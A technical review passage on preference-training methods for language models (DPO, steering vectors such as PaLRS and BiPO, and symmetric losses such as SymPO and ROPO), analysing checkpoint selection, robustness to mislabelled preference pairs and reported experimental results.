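La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, compared their method, PaLRS, with full DPO training on the same 100 pairs. PaLRS computes a vector by subtracting the mean activation for rejected responses from the mean for chosen ones. They made one vector from pairs about mathematics and another from pairs about code for each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

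PaLRS scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by 3% to 21% in relative terms on school maths problems and by 3% to 23% on programming problems. It was also about ten times faster, taking 31 seconds compared with DPO's 300 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

However, La Cava and Tagarelli searched for the best random seed, token position, layer and strength for every PaLRS vector, and reported the best combination. For DPO, they used the same settings for all models: three passes with batches of 8 (about 38 steps), a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1. With their declining learning rate, AdamW would move each parameter by only about 0.00002 in total.

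DPO seems to have barely changed some of the models. On programming, PaLRS beat both DPO and the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama by 2.6%, so DPO had not changed that model's score. DPO's loss was probably also almost linear over such a short run. The experiment is decent evidence that a tuned average of 100 pairs can improve a model, but it barely tests whether equal weights are better than saturating ones.

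### The Gemini experiment

Mark Kurzeja and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind tried BiPO, which they call BiDPO, on a much larger model, Gemini 1.5. They trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions in the prompt raised it by about 4. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters throughout the model, raised it by 17.8 points.

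After an update to Gemini 1.5, the vector lost its advantage over prompting. It still worked about as well as before, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the new model learned far more from examples in its prompt. Prompting with 256 examples now reached 95%, and LoRA reached at least 95%. Kurzeja and Turner ended the project and described the result as largely negative.

On the first version, a single training step on one question raised accuracy on other questions by more than 10 points. A linear loss would have done equally well, since the first step has the same direction under every loss. On the updated version, training on one question produced no significant gain. LoRA gained 13 points from 16 questions despite having far more parameters to fit, so a method with few parameters doesn't always need the least data.

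Small evaluations can also easily mislead. In this project, the vector seemed to raise the score on another benchmark from 25% to 56%, until the team discovered that a labelling error had reversed every correct answer.

### Choosing when to stop

The choice of checkpoint matters when training makes repeated passes over a small dataset. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs is unreliable for DPO, because that loss is a loose proxy for the quality of what the model writes.

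The held-out loss can rise even when a model ranks more pairs correctly. Suppose an early checkpoint ranks six of ten held-out pairs correctly, at z = 1, and the other four wrongly, at z = −0.5. Its log-sigmoid loss is 0.58. A later checkpoint ranks eight correctly at z = 4 and two wrongly at z = −4. Its loss is higher, at 0.82, because it is confident in its two mistakes. The loss can also mislead in the other direction, improving while both responses become less likely. Kruzhilov's two runs had nearly equal validation losses but very different win rates, which shows that such failures matter in practice.

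With a linear loss, held-out loss is even less useful for deciding when to stop training, because it keeps falling as long as the average margin on new pairs is positive and growing. Held-out accuracy may not help either. With fixed features, only the length of the weight vector changes after the first step, so accuracy stays the same. In a real network the features change and accuracy moves somewhat, but it could stay roughly steady while the model drifts far from the reference.

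As a remedy, Barla and colleagues train several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all the models assign high probability. Splitting the data is a drawback when there are few pairs, because dividing 300 pairs among three models leaves each with only 100.

Training loss can also be a poor guide to model quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared DPO runs that used the same kind of chosen response but rejected responses of different quality. The pairs with the worst rejected responses gave the lowest training loss but produced worse models than pairs with intermediate quality gaps. The paper raises overfitting as a possible cause. The model may also have learned less from the easiest pairs because their gradient weights fall quickly.

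### What to watch instead

The log-ratio of the chosen response, which is its log-probability minus its log-probability under the reference model, can reveal a failure that the margin does not. Jiaqiang Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 161 pairs of actions from simulated customer-service tasks. Across 16 configurations, this log-ratio was the most useful sign of a healthy checkpoint. The agent improved in runs where the log-ratio stayed positive but lost earlier abilities in runs where it turned negative, even though the latter had larger margins.

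The best configuration raised the average reward modestly, from 0.338 to 0.355, on the same tasks that had supplied the pairs. It improved 40 airline and retail tasks and worsened 25. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The warning sign is more convincing than the gain because it agrees with what is known about how margins grow.

Developers should measure this log-probability on held-out prompts, because a model can raise it on a small training set by memorising. They should also split the data by prompt before training, as Tang did by task. If pairs from one prompt appear on both sides of the split, the model can score well on held-out pairs whose chosen response was in the training data. It is best to average accuracy within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so that prompts with many pairs do not dominate.

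Small test sets make it hard to compare checkpoints. With 50 held-out prompts and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, larger than most differences between neighbouring checkpoints. Cross-validation, which trains several models and holds out different prompts each time, uses the data better but multiplies the training compute.

The most direct check is to compare the trained model's answers to new prompts with the starting model's. Some of those prompts should be unrelated to the training pairs. Bao and colleagues took vectors trained with the RePS objective on 72 pairs per concept and tested them on a short set of school maths problems. These vectors were among the better ones on AxBench, but they cut the 9-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy from 93% to 4%. Applying a separately trained vector to only four tokens of the prompt kept accuracy at 67%.

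## Mislabelled pairs and the loss of reward size

Preference labels are often wrong, and in a small dataset a few wrong ones can change the result. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put the share of wrong or ambiguous labels at 20% to 40%, for both human and language-model annotators. A linear loss has an unusual advantage, because random labelling errors do not change which model has the lowest expected loss. The same property prevents it from measuring how strong a preference is.

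### Why random flips cancel out

Mislabelling a pair swaps its chosen and rejected responses, which turns z into −z. Suppose this happens at random to a share ρ of the pairs, and that the loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every z. If L is a model's expected loss on correct labels, its expected loss on the noisy labels is

(1 − ρ)·L + ρ·(K − L) = (1 − 2ρ)·L + ρK.

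As long as ρ is below ½, a model with a lower loss on correct labels also has a lower loss on noisy labels, so the best model stays the same.

The linear loss is symmetric because −z and z add up to zero. The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric too, with K = 1. The log-sigmoid loss is not, as its exact split into half a linear loss and a penalty on moving away from the reference makes clear. Flips change the sign of the linear part but leave the penalty alone, so with z measured from the correct label, the expected loss becomes the average of

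−(1 − 2ρ)·z/2 + log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)).

With 40% of labels flipped at random, the linear part of the DPO loss shrinks to a fifth of its size in expectation, while the penalty is unchanged. Random label errors therefore act, in expectation, like stronger regularisation.

Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that the linear loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and shifting. Symmetry means that ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) for some constant K. If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) extends the result to more than two classes, for losses that treat all classes alike.

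They also explain that symmetric losses resist labelling errors in two ways. The sigmoid and ramp losses give little weight to badly ranked pairs, which are more likely to be mislabelled. The linear loss keeps full weight on well-ranked pairs, so the correctly labelled majority always outweighs the errors.

### How a few flips can mislead DPO

Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that randomly flipping even a small fraction of labels can reduce a linear model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Their result covers every smooth convex loss that decreases towards zero, including the log-sigmoid. It does not apply to the linear loss, because that loss has no lower bound.

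A version of their example has three kinds of pairs. The feature difference δ is (20, 0) for a quarter of the pairs, (1, 5) for another quarter and (1, −1) for the remaining half. The weights (1, 0) rank all of them correctly. But with 10% of the labels flipped, the log-sigmoid loss is lowest at weights of about (0.146, 0.177). These give the three kinds scores of 2.92, 1.03 and −0.03, so the model misranks the last kind, which is half the data.

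The problem comes from the pairs with δ = (20, 0). At a score of 2.92, a correctly labelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.05 and a mislabelled one has 0.95. The mislabelled 10% therefore contribute about twice as much gradient in total as the correct 90%, which keeps the weight on the first feature too low. The model then relies too much on the second feature, which favours the wrong response in half the pairs.

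Under a linear loss, the correct pairs outweigh the mislabelled ones by nine to one throughout training. The average of δ shrinks from (5.75, 0.75) to (4.6, 0.6) but keeps its direction, which ranks every kind correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on Long and Servedio's data with 800 training examples. The linear loss made no errors with up to 40% of labels flipped, while the hinge loss had an average error rate of 15% with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped.

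The squared loss is also robust for linear models, even though it is not symmetric, so the linear loss is less special than the theorem suggests. Flips shrink the average of δ but do not change the average products of features, because the two minus signs cancel, so the solution keeps its direction. IPO with fixed features would also be robust for this reason.

The choice of loss also matters less when the model is flexible. Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that if a model can give every pair its own score and data are unlimited, any standard classification loss leads to the right ranking despite the flips. For example, if 90% of raters prefer a response and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO's fitted probability drops to 74%, which is still above 50%, so the ranking is correct.

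### Small samples and uneven errors

The guarantee concerns expected loss, and a small sample can differ a lot from the expectation. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's linear loss and the best possible one is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on correct labels as on the noisy ones. With 40% of labels flipped (ρ = 0.4), the factor is 5. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so training on these noisy labels takes roughly 25 times as many pairs to match the accuracy of training on correct ones.

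In the earlier example with 1,000 features and independent noise, the average of 1,000 correctly labelled pairs ranks 76% of new pairs correctly. This falls to about 70% with 20% of the labels flipped and 58% with 40% flipped. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) analyse how generalisation declines with the noise rate for a broad family of losses, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC. They find that the decline depends on both the number of samples and the data distribution.

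The proof also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because annotators make more mistakes on similar responses. If each pair has its own flip rate ρ, a symmetric loss multiplies that pair's expected loss by 1 − 2ρ. Training then gives more weight to the obvious pairs, and the best model can change if it cannot fit every pair.

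Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided errors can be treated as random ones, since swapping the order of two responses reverses the label. This holds for an annotator who favours whichever response comes first, as long as the order is random, but it fails for one of their examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers whatever their quality. Suppose unbiased raters would prefer GPT-4's answer to a prompt 30% of the time, and bias reverses 40% of the judgements against it. GPT-4's answer then wins 58% of the time (30% plus 0.4 × 70%). Only 28% of the labels are wrong, but they reverse the majority preference, so a symmetric loss will learn the wrong one.

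### Ranking without strength

Symmetry also removes information about how strong a preference is. If a share p of raters prefers a response, the expected loss for that pair is

p·ℓ(z) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−z) = (2p − 1)·ℓ(z) + (1 − p)·K.

For any symmetric loss, the best z depends on p only through the sign of 2p − 1, so a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one give the same best z. For a linear loss with scores limited to between −B and B, Van Rooyen and colleagues found that the best score is B when p is above ½ and −B when it is below. The table gives the best z for B = 5.

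| Raters who prefer the response | Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid, 20% flips | Linear, with or without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.04 | −0.02 | −5 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 5 |

When labels are correct, the log-sigmoid loss recovers the strength of each preference. Flipped labels compress its scores but preserve their order, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo the compression. The DPO variant rDPO builds this correction into the loss. In practice, recovering strength also requires conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs, because a pair judged only once looks unanimous.

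Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right ranking is enough for training to raise the expected true reward above the reference model's. This is a weak guarantee because it doesn't establish how much better the model becomes, and a model that treats a 51% preference like a 99% one still makes large changes for preferences that barely exist.

A linear loss can fail to recover even the ranking when the same response appears in several comparisons. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) showed that many common convex losses for pairwise comparisons can fail in this way, even with little noise, because each item has a single score that must fit all its comparisons.

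Suppose four responses, W, X, Y and Z, are listed from best to worst, and the better response wins 90% of the time. Of the comparisons, 45% are between W and X, 45% between Y and Z, and 10% between X and Y. X is mostly compared with W, which is better, so it loses more often than it wins. Y is mostly compared with Z, which is worse, so it wins more often than it loses. With limits on each reward, the linear loss gives X the lowest allowed reward and Y the highest, which reverses their order. The log-sigmoid loss ranks all four correctly, because equally spaced rewards can match all the preferences. The ramp loss also ranks them correctly if the limits leave room for a gap of at least 1 between neighbours.

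### SymPO on handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues proposed Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid loss with a symmetric one. They first tested several losses by training reward models on pairs of images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each image's reward was its digit, and they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs, and the table gives its accuracy at picking the larger digit in new pairs.

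| Labels flipped | Log-sigmoid | Hinge | Linear | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

With no added flips, the linear loss is 12 points behind the log-sigmoid loss. The two are equal at 20% flips, and the linear loss is about 3 points ahead at 40%. The ramp and sigmoid losses beat both at every flip rate, including zero. About 9% of the Bradley-Terry labels favour the smaller digit, mostly when the two digits are close. These labels count as errors here, which may explain why ramp and sigmoid lead even without added flips.

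The linear loss probably did poorly on unflipped labels because it pushes every reward to one of two limits, not because training failed. Nishimori and colleagues clipped each image's reward to between −20 and 20. The digits 5 to 9 win more comparisons than they lose, so a linear loss pushes their rewards to 20 and those of 0 to 4 to −20. Of the 45 pairs of different digits, 25 have one digit from each group, and the model ranks these correctly. It can only guess on the other 20, because both digits have the same reward. The expected accuracy is (25 + 10)/45, or 77.8%, almost exactly the measured 77.7%.

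The noise theorem does not explain why ramp and sigmoid succeed either, since it covers the linear loss equally well. A likelier reason is that they limit how much a network memorises wrong labels, which it has time to do in 100 epochs. Once the network has learned the general pattern, a mislabelled pair has a very negative z, where the ramp and sigmoid losses have almost no gradient, while the log-sigmoid loss gives that pair nearly its maximum weight.

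### SymPO on language models

Nishimori and colleagues tried only the sigmoid and ramp losses on language models, because these had done best on the digits. There is no result for the linear loss in this setting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on the chosen responses, then trained it for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) or UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent and includes ROPO's loss, which mixes the log-sigmoid and sigmoid losses.

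| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

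The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every comparison, but much of its lead existed before any labels were flipped. When the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, DPO lost 4.9 points on HH and 4.8 on UltraFeedback, while the sigmoid loss lost 3.7 and 2.6. Its greater robustness therefore added only about 1 to 2 points to its lead. These effects are far smaller than on the digits, possibly because the language models were trained on each pair only once and had less chance to memorise errors.

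The ten random seeds behind each score varied the generated answers but not the training runs, so the reported significance tests leave out variation between training runs. It is surprising that rDPO did no better than DPO, since it was given the true flip rate. The paper's appendix prints the rDPO correction with the wrong sign, and if the code has the same error, the comparison did not test rDPO.

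The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes SymPO as competitive with or better than existing robust methods when noise is high, which is a fair summary of these numbers.

### The cost of flat ends

The digit experiment suggests that a loss that is flat at both ends can provide robustness without the linear loss's poor fit. But such a loss has a weak gradient on badly ranked pairs, some of which have correct labels. Suppose training on other pairs has pushed a correctly labelled pair to z = −4. In the simple growth model, with time scaled so that every loss starts at the same speed from z = 0, the pair's own gradient brings z back to zero in 2.5 units of time under the log-sigmoid loss, 4 under the linear loss and about 16 under the sigmoid loss. Under the ramp loss it never does, because the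 gradient is zero below z = −1.

Image classification is a more extreme case. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The mean absolute error (MAE) is one minus the probability of the labelled class, and it matches the sigmoid loss when there are only two classes. They bounded the linear loss by dividing each image's scores by the length of the score vector. Their α-MAE loss is a mixture of the linear loss and MAE.

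| Loss | CIFAR-10, no flips | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, no flips | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Linear | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

Here the linear loss fits correct labels almost as well as cross-entropy (the multi-class counterpart of the log-sigmoid loss), while MAE fails badly on CIFAR-100. So the linear loss's weakness on the digits depends on how the experiment limited the scores, and a loss with flat ends is not always safe. But the risk is probably smaller for preference training than MAE's failure suggests. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the right class a probability of about 1%, where MAE's gradient is about a hundredth of cross-entropy's. A preference pair starts at z = 0, where the sigmoid loss has its largest gradient,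 even if the reference model ranks the pair wrongly.

Errors that confuse similar classes gave less consistent results. At a 40% rate of such errors on CIFAR-100, the linear loss scored 42.6% and cross-entropy 45.5%. A different learning-rate schedule reversed the order, with scores of 64.8% for the linear loss and 49.1% for cross-entropy.

### ROPO: a mixture of two losses

Liang and colleagues' Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO) adds some of DPO's loss to the sigmoid loss:

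[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(z) + α·σ(−z)].

The paper's main experiments use α = 14, so the sigmoid part dominates. The table compares gradient weights, scaled to equal 1 at z = 0.

| z | Log-sigmoid | ROPO, α = 14 | Sigmoid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |

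ROPO's weight on a pair stays at about a quarter of its peak or higher, however badly the model ranks the pair, so the model can still learn to rank a correctly labelled pair correctly. The log-sigmoid part of the loss also preserves some information about how strongly raters prefer a response. For a response that 60% of raters prefer, the best fitted probability is 60% under DPO, 88% under ROPO and 100% under the sigmoid loss alone. Liang and colleagues preserve this information partly so that models do not simply override minority views.

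The full method also discards the pairs with the highest loss during training, on the assumption that many are mislabelled. DPO's loss separates correct from wrong labels poorly. If 60% of raters prefer a response and 30% of labels are flipped, DPO's best fit gives that response a 54% probability of being preferred, so a correct label has a loss of 0.62 and a wrong one 0.78. At its optimum, the sigmoid loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. In a test on summaries with Llama-2-7B, about 60% of the pairs in the fifth of the data with the highest ROPO loss were mislabelled, compared with 34% in the fifth with the highest DPO loss.

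Liang and colleagues then added the parts of the method one at a time. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4 to compare Mistral's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

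ROPO's loss alone scores 3.7 points higher than DPO when 40% of labels are flipped and 1.4 points lower when none are. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in this table the change of loss contributes more at both 20% and 40%. The 1.4-point deficit is uncertain because that DPO score comes from a published model that Liang and colleagues did not train. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, ROPO's loss beat DPO on both datasets when no labels were flipped.
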